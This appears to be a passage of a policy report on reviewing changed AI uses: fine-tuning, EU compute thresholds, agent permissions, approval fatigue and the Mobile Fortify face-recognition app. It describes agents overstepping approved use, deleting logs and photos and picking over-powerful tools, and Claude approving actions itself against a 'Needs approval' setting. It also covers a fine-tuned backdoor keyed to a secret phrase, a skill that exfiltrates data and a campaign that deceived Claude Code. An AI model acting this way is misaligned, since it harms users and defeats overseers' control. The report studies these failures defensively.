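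The brittleness is a problem for anyone who has to approve a fine-tuned model, even if the underlying change is shallow. If small features of the data can decide the result, even an honest description of the data is not enough to show that the model is safe. A repair is also no more permanent than the safeguards it replaces, because further fine-tuning may undo it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activity inside the original model, before any narrow training, partly predicted how it would answer particular questions afterward. That might eventually help reviewers choose what to test, but they would still have to test the finished model.

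### The same model in a new job

People can also change what a model is for without retraining it. Schnurr describes a company that pays for access to a general-purpose chatbot and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the model a job description, CVs and prewritten instructions, and gets back a ranked shortlist. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it did no training.

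In another of Schnurr's examples, university teachers use a chatbot to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade students by hand against those solutions. It is unclear whether this changes the chatbot's purpose, because a general-purpose chatbot has no original approval to compare this use with.

After fine-tuning, the developer's test results no longer describe the model the customer has. When only the task changes, the results still describe the model correctly but may cover the wrong task. Both problems can arise together, and the customer need not have caused either. Schnurr mentions a supplier that replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring product with a newer one, significantly changing the accuracy of the product's predictions. The employer still has the same product and contract, but its earlier checks are now of little use.

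### The one-third line

The AI Act also imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, but it doesn't specify when someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider. The European Commission (2025) said in guidelines issued in July 2025 that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which roughly means its potential for large-scale harm. An indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

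The one-third threshold apparently still applies. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to July 18, 2026, which may mean they were revised or may be an error for 2025. But *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) still describes the threshold.

Developers measure training compute in operations, meaning single arithmetic steps. Suppose a developer used 3×10²⁵ operations to train a model, and a company then fine-tunes it with 10²²:

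- The line is a third of 3×10²⁵, which is 10²⁵.
- The fine-tuning used 10²² ÷ (3×10²⁵) of the original compute, or about 0.03 percent.
- The company would have to do a thousand times as much training to reach the line.

The experiments on emergent misalignment were much smaller still. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model on 5,400 examples, and the largest model had 671 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of a word). Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per example, training it would have taken only about 2×10¹⁹ operations. In one run, this model was still safe after 8 of 40 training steps but became misaligned later, and no plausible compute threshold could have separated the two versions.

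If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Oddly, a company that used 5×10²⁴ operations to modify the model in the example would become a provider if it could not find out or estimate the original compute, but not if it knew the figure.

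#### The case for a compute line

A company can calculate its compute before it starts training, and a regulator can check the figure without arguing about what counts as bad behavior. A compute threshold also helps small firms. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

Setting the threshold relative to the original compute treats large and small models alike, because training on the same data takes more operations for a larger model. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Commission's AI Office earlier proposed a fixed threshold of 3×10²¹ operations for ordinary general-purpose models. A fine-tune of 10²² operations would have exceeded it, but so would many routine changes to large models.

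The line is also easier to defend given its limited purpose. It decides who has to document a general-purpose model, while Article 25 deals separately with people who turn a system to a high-risk use. With most models, a company that crosses the line has to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarize its new training data, but it does not have to examine whether the new version is safe. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risks.

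#### The case against it

The basic objection is that the amount of compute used to modify a model doesn't indicate how much its behavior changes. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten examples that removed its safeguards cost less than 20 cents. Afdideh and colleagues, citing an objection by Hacker and Holweg, point out that some methods can change behavior substantially with hardly any training and negligible compute. Knowledge editing rewrites particular facts stored in a model, and activation steering shifts its internal calculations in a chosen direction while it runs.

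The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its compute threshold, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". It expects people to use more compute for modifications in the future. The threshold would then be relevant to more companies, but modifications that use little compute would still fall below it.

Small changes can also add up. If ten companies each fine-tune the previous company's version, each may use far less than a third of the original model's compute, and the guidelines do not clearly require anyone to track the total. Reviewers of surgical mesh had the same problem when they compared each product with the one before it.

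The guidelines leave some room for judgment, since the one-third figure is only an indicator of a significant change. A regulator could argue that a tiny fine-tune significantly changed a powerful model's systemic risk by removing its safeguards. The Commission's FAQ makes that argument harder, because it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one third. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's highest court can settle what the Act means.

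The compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide who writes the documentation, but a poor way to decide whether a changed model needs a new safety check. It would be better for the modifier to run a standard set of tests before and after fine-tuning, with a closer review if the results get noticeably worse. Given what Domingues and colleagues found, the tests would have to score several kinds of misbehavior separately. They would cost a small firm some money, but much less than taking on all of a provider's duties.

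### Who could approve a change

Who holds the parameters determines whether anyone other than the modifier can run such tests. A company that hosts a model keeps it on its own servers and fine-tunes it there on data that customers send. With an open-weight model, customers can do all of this themselves.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse a fine-tune | The host | Only the people doing the training |
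| What the developer or host can examine | The training data and the finished model | Its own simulations, before release |
| Who can withdraw a harmful version | The host | A website that shares it, but copies remain with people who have downloaded it |

Under the guidelines, control of the parameters may help determine whether the original provider or the customer counts as the modifier. A host that keeps control could therefore remain responsible for the versions its customers order. That would be sensible, because only the host can inspect every stage.

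Companies that host fine-tuning have had trouble screening out harmful training data, at least in the past. In 2023 OpenAI already screened the data that customers uploaded, but none of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples set off its checks. When the researchers tried GPT-4 as a screener, it flagged all 100 as harmful but missed another set of ten examples, which contained nothing offensive and taught the model to obey. Training on those ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful answers from zero to 87.3 percent.

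Testing the finished model catches more than screening the data, but a determined customer can train the model to pass the test. Qi and colleagues trained a model that misbehaved mainly when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2 percent of ordinary test requests and to 63.3 percent of the same requests with the phrase added. Screening the data can also be a problem for honest customers, such as a hospital that is unwilling or unable to let a host read its patients' notes.

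A host can also make accidents less likely by giving customers the intermediate versions of a model saved during training, so they can pick one that is still safe. OpenAI's service did not provide these, so Schreiber and Goldstein retrained GPT-4o with much smaller adjustments at each step, which removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the coding skill. But even a careful host knows only what the customer tells it about the job. It can check that the hospital's model still refuses dangerous requests, but the hospital has to decide whether the model may advise nurses.

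#### The last check before an open release

The developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate later modifications before it publishes the parameters. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. Even then, it performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It might be slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

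OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach the High level, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

This review was much better than testing only the version OpenAI planned to publish. Few attackers could match the company's training methods at the time, so the simulation was probably harsher than most real attempts. But attackers' methods will improve, and OpenAI cannot recall the parameters when they do. The tests also covered only two kinds of harm, and OpenAI set the risk levels, ran the tests and made the decision itself.

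OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models is also a weak check on the combined effect of many releases. The company reports in its model card that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. This is a fair reason to think that one more release adds little danger. But if every developer reasons this way, the capabilities available to everyone can rise a little with each release without anyone approving the total increase.

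#### Licenses and sharing sites

After release, the developer's remaining control is mostly legal. A license can forbid certain uses, but the prohibition can get lost as people copy and modify the model. The AI Act exempts some free and open-source models from some documentation requirements. To qualify, a model must have a license that lets people modify it and distribute their version under different terms, including proprietary ones. The guidelines allow, but don't require, the developer to insist that later versions keep the same or comparable terms, and to include reasonable safety restrictions. Someone who downloads a later version may therefore receive a license without the original restriction, and may not know it existed.

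Sites that share models can check versions that the developer never sees. Hugging Face's rules prohibited content published without the consent of the people it depicts. In the sample they examined more closely, Hawkins and colleagues found 197 deepfake variants on Hugging Face, compared with 1,884 on Civitai. Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual pictures of real people on the site. They did not clearly ban a model for making such pictures if its sample images were not sexual, so the site was judging models by their samples rather than their use.

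Stricter enforcement seems possible. Civitai also banned photorealistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no models designed to make them. A few accounts supplied many of the deepfake variants, including one that uploaded 975, so banning the most active uploaders might have reduced the supply considerably. It would not have affected copies people had already downloaded.

A hospital can fine-tune its own copy of an open-weight model without involving the developer, a host or a sharing site. Its doctors are then the only people who can approve the new version. They would have to repeat both their own check of the summaries and the developer's safety tests, which they may not know how to run.

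## AI agents: how added tools and permissions widen use

A hospital can change what its model is for without retraining it, by connecting it to another system. A model that only summarizes patients' notes becomes an agent when somebody gives it access to the hospital's ordering system, which lets it order blood tests. Its use can widen further if its owner adds tools or lets it read more data. Users may also let it work longer before they look at the result, or stop confirming each step. It may hand part of a task to another agent with different permissions.

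Many additions to agents come from strangers. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied "skills", bundles of instructions and code that people download to teach an agent a new job. One skill was presented as a way to track a user's hours of focused work and graph them. Its instructions also told the agent to send the report to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram, along with details of the computer and the commands its owner had typed. The researchers' detection software checked 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and found that 6,590, almost 10 percent, took sensitive actions that the user's request did not authorize or require. Some of those skills were probably malicious, but a careless developer can produce the same result.

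Permissions also accumulate because nobody removes old ones. *MCP-38* (2026) is a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It describes tools that request more access for each new feature and keep that access after the feature is removed.

### Permission, instruction and approved use

An agent's permissions can be wider than its approved use, which is the job that someone with authority examined and allowed. Both are separate from an instruction, which is what a user asks for on a particular occasion. An action can comply with any one of the three and violate another.

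The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, describes a company that gives an agent broad access to its files so that it can install security patches. An employee outside the IT team asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which an investigator would need after a break-in. Its permissions allow this, and it is following an instruction, but the company approved it only for installing patches.

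Instructions can also fail to convey what the user meant. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* mentions a user who asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office tasks, to clean up a desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a test in which a user told a coding agent to deploy a project by running a certain program. The agent did so, but the program also replaced the project's source code with a comment.

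| Action | Permission | Instruction | Approved use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting firewall logs because an employee asked | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deleting family photos while tidying a desktop | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Paying a valid invoice that a manager said to hold back | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paying a valid invoice above the agent's spending limit | No | Yes | Yes |

In the last case, the agent stops and somebody has to deal with the invoice by hand. People notice a missing permission the same day because it interrupts their work, and they usually fix it by granting more permissions. There is much less pressure to remove an unnecessary permission, because it causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

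### An invoice agent with six permissions

Suppose a company sets up an agent with three permissions. It can read invoices that staff have saved in a folder, look up purchase orders, and enter invoices in the ledger. An accountant checks the entries and pays them. Over the next year the agent gains three more permissions, each with a good reason and its own approval:

| New permission | Reason | What the approver checked |
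|---|---|---|
| Read email from outside the company | Staff were tired of saving invoices by hand | Whether the agent would expose private messages |
| Message colleagues | Orders often lacked a manager's signature | Whether it would send too many reminders |
| Make payments up to $10,000 | The accountant spent two days a month on small bills | Whether payments matched the ledger |

Increasing an agent's permissions from three to six raises the number of possible pairs from 3 to 15. Most of the new pairs are harmless, such as looking up purchase orders and messaging colleagues. But an agent that can read outside email and make payments can pay a stranger who sends it a convincing invoice.

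Neither approver had reason to consider that the agent might pay a fake invoice sent by email. When the company let the agent read email, the agent could not make payments, so a fake invoice would still have reached the accountant. When the company let it make payments, the approver tested it on past invoices that staff had saved, and the payments matched the ledger. The payments would match even if an invoice were fake, because the agent writes the ledger.

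*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes both parts of this problem. In "capability flow", legitimate skills with separate permissions combine to cross a safety boundary. In "trust transfer", the output of an earlier step makes a risky later step look legitimate, as the ledger entry does here.

The number of combinations grows even faster when larger groups are included. Groups of two or more permissions rise from 4 to 57, and nobody is going to review 57 groups. But reviewing pairs is manageable if the company does it each time it adds a permission, because the new permission forms pairs only with those the agent already has. The fourth permission adds three pairs, the fifth four and the sixth five. Whoever approves payments would need a list of the agent's existing permissions and would have to consider five pairs, which might take an hour.

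The company might not have to give up either permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that least privilege, the principle of limiting an agent to the access it needs, involves more than choosing its tools. A company can also restrict the details of each action, including the recipient and the amount. If the agent could pay only bank accounts that a person had already verified, the fake invoice would not be paid, but most genuine ones would.

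The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners includes a similar scenario, in which a company reviews a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

### How much excess access agents have

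Excess permissions predate AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud computing accounts, which used only 1 percent of their permissions. Another study it cites found excess permissions in 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Excess permissions tend to last because the people and programs that hold them rarely use them.

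Agents may be less restrained than employees. The same paper reports a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, where a tool with fewer privileges would often have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 percent of cases. A forgotten permission is therefore a greater risk when an agent has it than when an employee has it without knowing.

### What users do as they gain experience

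The best data on how closely people supervise agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent.

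Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from a user's request to the point where the agent stops.) Anthropic concludes that users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring. That is plausible, but Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of how well users monitor the agent.

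Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 percent lasted at least about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, although they became somewhat shorter afterward. During a long turn, an agent may do something irreversible before anyone interrupts it. In a broader sample of actions by customers' agents, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But nearly half of that sample was software engineering, where people can test the results and undo many mistakes, while a company that pays a fraudster may never get the money back.

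Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found the opposite, with users interrupting 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns and the agent asking for clarification in only 3.0 to 3.2 percent. The two studies covered different users and sessions, so both may be accurate, but it would be unwise to rely on an agent to stop whenever it is unsure.

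By the summer of 2026, many users had removed the confirmations altogether. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of command-line users had written standing rules that let certain commands run without confirmation, and most of those rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything.

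### When people approve without reading

Requiring people to confirm every action might not restore control, because they stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. An experiment described in Anthropic's announcement shows carelessness, though the approval rate alone does not, since most commands are safe.

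A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Neither the tester nor auto mode stopped 110 of them.

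The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer with an employer's code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because auto mode lets customers get more work out of its product. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss, and the decline during sessions is what one would expect if people were tiring of the requests.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Users can switch back. On this evidence the change probably prevents more harm than it causes, but Anthropic decided for many people at once that software would confirm actions they used to confirm themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found a less open version of this in May and June, when Claude sometimes approved an action itself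 without telling the user, even with the setting "Needs approval" selected. In the paper's example, Claude created a draft email, which is nearly harmless, but the user had asked to make that decision.

People pay more attention when a request is worth reading. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 percent of individual commands. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. Another approach is to show an approver a command's likely effects instead of the command itself. *Shall We Approve?* runs each command in a sealed copy of the system and reports the effects. The typical report was 0.9 kilobytes long, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record. The approver in that test appears to have been an AI model, so people might still skip the report.

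An organization can also test its approvers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve everything as a formality, an agent is more autonomous than the policy states. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people reject or edit proposals, and planting proposals that contain a significant error but are blocked from taking effect. The company with the invoice agent could add a fake invoice every month and see whether anyone caught it.

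Approval fatigue is a good argument against asking people to confirm hundreds of commands a day, but not against asking them to approve a new permission, which might happen a few times a year. Automated checks are also much less suited to approving permissions than to screening commands. Auto mode looks for dangerous actions and compares each one with the user's request. If the user has asked the agent to pay this week's invoices, paying a convincing fake one matches the request. The check cannot take into account that the company never considered letting strangers' emails lead to payments unless somebody has given it that information.

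### Claude Code in an espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The company banned the accounts as it found them, warned the affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

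This was deliberate misuse rather than gradual expansion. The attackers used a coding tool for a purpose its supplier prohibited, and they deceived the model about what they were doing. A confirmation step protects others only if the person confirming has a reason to refuse, and here the attackers themselves chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

The case is also difficult for a supplier because security firms do similar work for clients who want to find weaknesses in their own systems. The difference is whether the owner of the computers has agreed, and usually the only evidence of that available to a model is the user's claim. Most of this account comes only from Anthropic, which could see only the use of its own models.

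### Credentials that record who authorized what

Agents often log in to a website or service as if they were the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends explicit delegation instead, in which the agent presents a credential that names both itself and the user who delegated the authority.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, work this out in detail. They build on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people use one account to log in to other sites. Their design has three digital tokens:

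- a user token, which identifies the person;
- an agent token, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits;
- a delegation token, which the user signs and which links the other two, states what the agent may do, and says when the authority expires or how to revoke it.

A service checks all three before it lets the agent act. The invoice agent's bank, for example, could confirm that the head of finance had authorized this agent to make payments of up to $10,000 until the end of the year. It would reject a $50,000 payment but accept an $8,000 payment to the fraudster, because the token is genuine and the amount is within the limit. A credential can prove that somebody granted a permission, but not that they considered how it would combine with the agent's other permissions.

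South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files and databases, from limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report. They recommend using resource limits as the foundation because ordinary software can enforce them exactly. Task limits usually have to be written in plain language, and a model may misread a phrase like "sensitive data". This is sound engineering, but it means that keeping an agent to its approved use still depends on the less reliable task limits. South and colleagues suggest having a model translate a user's plain-language limits into precise rules for the user to check, but they admit that the user may miss errors and that old instructions may no longer fit once someone adds new resources.

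Credentials are most useful when one agent hands work to another. In an example from South and colleagues, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and passes on the limits its user set. The accounting agent replies with a precise version of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the first agent approves that version, and the system logs it.

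Current systems mostly lack a record that traces an agent's actions back to their authorization. *AIP* (2026) explains that when work passes through several agents, standard OAuth identifies the last agent but not the chain of authorization behind it. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the Model Context Protocol provides no verifiable link between an agent's use of a tool and the consent that justified it.

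Approval of each specific action may come sooner for payments than for other uses of agents. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's signed authorization applies only to the contents of one transaction. This should prevent an agent from changing the recipient afterward, but it will not help if an accountant signs for a fake invoice. The paper also proposes checking each payment against a total limit, which would cap the loss.

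Better records also reduce privacy. South and colleagues warn that identity providers such as Google could track which services each agent visits.

#### NIST's project

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on these problems in February 2026. Its draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), consists largely of questions. One is how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Another, close to the invoice problem, is how an organization should judge the sensitivity of the combined information when an agent gets new tools and data, and decide who may see it.

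The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which describes a talk scheduled for November 10 on NIST's next steps. Meanwhile, NIST had begun a series of blog posts on the subject, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

The planned result is a practical guide, with worked examples, to applying existing standards to agents inside organizations. It would help companies link each agent's actions to a person's authorization, but would not require anyone to do so. The first phase excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

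### Permissions that expire or cover one task

When a permission expires, somebody has to grant it again and may notice that it is no longer needed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check an agent's access only at startup and then rely on that decision. Expiry works best for forgotten permissions. The invoice agent uses its email access every day, so a manager would probably renew it with no more thought than a programmer gives to the fiftieth command. Renewal would be more useful if the manager had to look at what the company had added since the last approval.

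Withdrawing a permission early can be complicated if several people have granted it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design called VERA, in which a shared agent stays accessible as long as one independent line of authorization remains. This stops one department from breaking another's work, but a worried manager who withdraws consent may not stop the agent.

A stricter method gives an agent only the permissions that its current task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this with 600 written tasks from an invented company. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9 percent of the risk-weighted exposure. Adding a small model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed removed 84.4 percent. But 21 percent of the test tasks lost at least one permission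 they required. Noyan had set 10 percent in advance as the most a real company could accept. Employees whose tasks fail that often would probably demand broad permissions again.

Noyan also tried banning risky combinations of permissions. Without the task model, the bans removed 11.5 to 13.6 percent of the exposure in three departments and blocked 6 to 31 percent of their legitimate tasks. Banning a pair is therefore a crude remedy if many ordinary jobs need both permissions.

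Limits on each task would only partly protect the company with the invoice agent. The company could let the agent read email in the morning and make payments in the afternoon, but never do both at once. If the agent copied the fraudster's bank details into the ledger in the morning, though, it could still use those details for a payment in the afternoon. The company would also need a rule about where payment details may come from.

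### Who is answerable

Suppose the invoice agent pays the fraudster. An employee had told it to pay the week's bills, three managers had each approved a new permission, and a supplier had built the agent and chosen its default settings.

The company is likely to be responsible to outsiders for what its agent does. Agency law governs people who act for others. Under its doctrine of apparent authority, a company can be bound by its agent's actions if an outsider could reasonably believe that the agent had authority, even if the company never gave it. South and colleagues think it is uncertain how such doctrines will apply to software. They discuss a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its own service. Verifiable credentials would reduce the need to argue about whether an agent appeared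 to have authority, but a company that had signed a broad credential would find it hard to deny granting that authority.

Each of the company's three managers could truthfully say that their own approval was reasonable. The gynecologists, manufacturers and regulators who approved surgical mesh were in much the same position. The employer should be responsible for the combined permissions, because it is the only party that can see all six and knows what it wanted the agent to do. The simplest way to do this is to name one person who must check the full list before approving each addition. The employee who asked for the bills to be paid should answer for that request, but not for permissions others granted.

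The supplier should answer for how its controls work. If a setting called "Needs approval" lets the software approve some actions itself, or a new default removes a confirmation that a customer relied on, it is unfair to put all the blame on the customer. The supplier's share of the blame is larger when there is no employer, as with the family photos. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and one from the company Browser Use, gave users no way to get involved while a task was running. Twelve of the 30 provided no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

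The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) listed "accountability gaps" among the risks when it released the six agencies' guidance. To close such a gap, the company needs to log the agent's actions and also record who approved each permission, for what purpose, and which other permissions the agent had at the time. The log alone is not enough, because the fraudulent payment will look like any other.

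## How a new use is reviewed, and what reviews have caught

A company that logs its invoice agent's actions still needs someone to compare the log with the approvals, preferably before the next payment goes out. That comparison is a review. What a review can catch depends largely on four properties:

- when it happens, which can be before the use starts, while it is going on, or after something has gone wrong;
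- who conducts it, and whether that person wants the use to go ahead;
- what evidence the reviewer sees;
- whether the reviewer can stop the use or only recommend that someone else stop it.

It also matters whether the reviewer is judging one act or a whole practice. The Dallas grand jury judged one killing. Someone reviewing the practice of killing with robots would have needed to know how often the method fails and where police would use it next, and one case can't show either. But reviewing a single act can reveal a fact that reviewers of the practice never saw, as happened with an American face-recognition app.

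### Mobile Fortify

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used to match faces mainly at airports and border crossings. It then developed a phone app called Mobile Fortify and gave it to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country. Both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* quotes a leaked email in which ICE told its officers to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know".

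An agent photographs someone's face, and the app sends the picture to the CBP service that checks travelers. If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingers and search a fingerprint database. The app can return a name, a date of birth and a possible citizenship status. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* reports that people cannot refuse, and that CBP keeps every picture and fingerprint for 15 years, even when the person is a citizen or the search finds no match.

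Good results at an airport are weak evidence that the app works on a street. At an airport, CBP can compare a traveler with the few hundred people booked on a flight. Mobile Fortify compares a face with databases holding 200 million images, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*, and Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives a much higher figure. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100 million comparisons (an invented rate):

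- A check against 300 passengers would produce a false match about three times in a million.
- A search of 200 million images would produce two false matches on average, every time.

Engineers can make the software stricter for large searches, but then it misses more true matches. The person's chance to correct a mistake also differs. When a match is in doubt at the border, CBP checks the traveler's passport, but 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reported that ICE has called the app's result a "definitive" determination of immigration status.

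#### What the privacy officers approved

DHS starts with a privacy threshold analysis, a short form that officials use to decide whether a new system needs a full privacy impact assessment. The privacy officers of CBP and ICE found that Mobile Fortify needed one. They then decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient", according to the *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and other civil liberties groups sent to DHS.

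One of the existing documents was a 2019 assessment of an ICE enforcement database. It covered taking biometric data from people ICE already knew, who were under investigation or facing removal, but agents use Mobile Fortify on anyone they meet. Like the reviewers of surgical mesh, the officers had relied on a similarity to something already approved, but the similarity did not extend to whose faces ICE would scan.

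EPIC dates the analysis to May 12, 2025, while Biometric Update and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project date it to February. Both dates are before May 20, when ICE began using the app according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, so ICE can truthfully claim that privacy officers looked at the app first. Biometric Update objects that DHS treated an initial screening as final approval. That seems right, because the officers themselves found that the app needed more than a screening.

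ICE clearly did not complete a second assessment before using Mobile Fortify. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires an AI impact assessment for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. DHS classified Mobile Fortify as high-impact. In January 2026, eight months after launch, DHS's inventory listed ICE's impact assessment as still in progress, along with the independent review, monitoring, appeal process and pre-deployment testing. ICE also stated in the entry that it had not tested the matching models itself because CBP owned them.

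This did not break OMB's rule, which gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop. But ICE was using the app in the field before it had finished listing what could go wrong. According to WIRED's reporting, as summarized by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, ICE had used the app in the field 100,000 times by early February, which is about 380 scans a day.

#### Who caught the problems

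404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* first revealed the app, Mobile Fortify, in June 2025, about five weeks after launch, using leaked emails. In September, nine senators asked ICE to stop using it (*Democratic Senators Letter to ICE about Mobile Fortify*, 2025). The clearest evidence of error came from one arrest. A CBP official testified that agents had scanned a detained woman's face and the app had returned two different names, both wrong. One case cannot establish an error rate, but testing before launch should have measured how often such errors occur.

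Official reviews came later. Cuffari (2026), the DHS inspector general, told two senators that his office had announced an audit on February 4 of how the department collects, shares and protects biometric data in immigration enforcement. There was no sign of a published report by early December. Illinois and Chicago had raised ICE's use of the app in a lawsuit the month before the audit began. EPIC's *DHS accused of tracking immigration observers and retaliating through Global Entry* (2026) describes a July lawsuit by EPIC and three citizens, who say agents photographed, scanned or identified them while they observed immigration operations.

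| Review | When | Reviewer | Evidence | Could it stop the app? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy threshold analysis | Before launch | Privacy officers at CBP and ICE | A description of the data the app would collect | They could have insisted on a new assessment first |
| AI impact assessment | Unfinished after eight months of use | ICE | Test results and expected harms | Yes, from April 2026, but ICE would have had to stop itself |
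| Inspector general's audit | Announced after eight months of use | An independent office within DHS | Records of how DHS handles biometric data | No, it can only recommend |
| Lawsuits | From January 2026 | Federal courts | What the parties can obtain and prove | Yes |

DHS told The Washington Post that the app was under "formal privacy oversight" with "strict limits" on the use of data. Outsiders could check that claim only because 404 Media had obtained the threshold analysis through a public records request. In December 2025 the department's privacy office ordered staff to label all future analyses as drafts, which would exempt them from such requests, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts*. DHS reportedly removed several career officials who questioned whether the order was legal. According to Immigration Policy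 Tracking Project's *DHS removes privacy policy for mobile applications from website*, EPIC also alleges that DHS dropped its privacy policy for mobile apps around February 2025.

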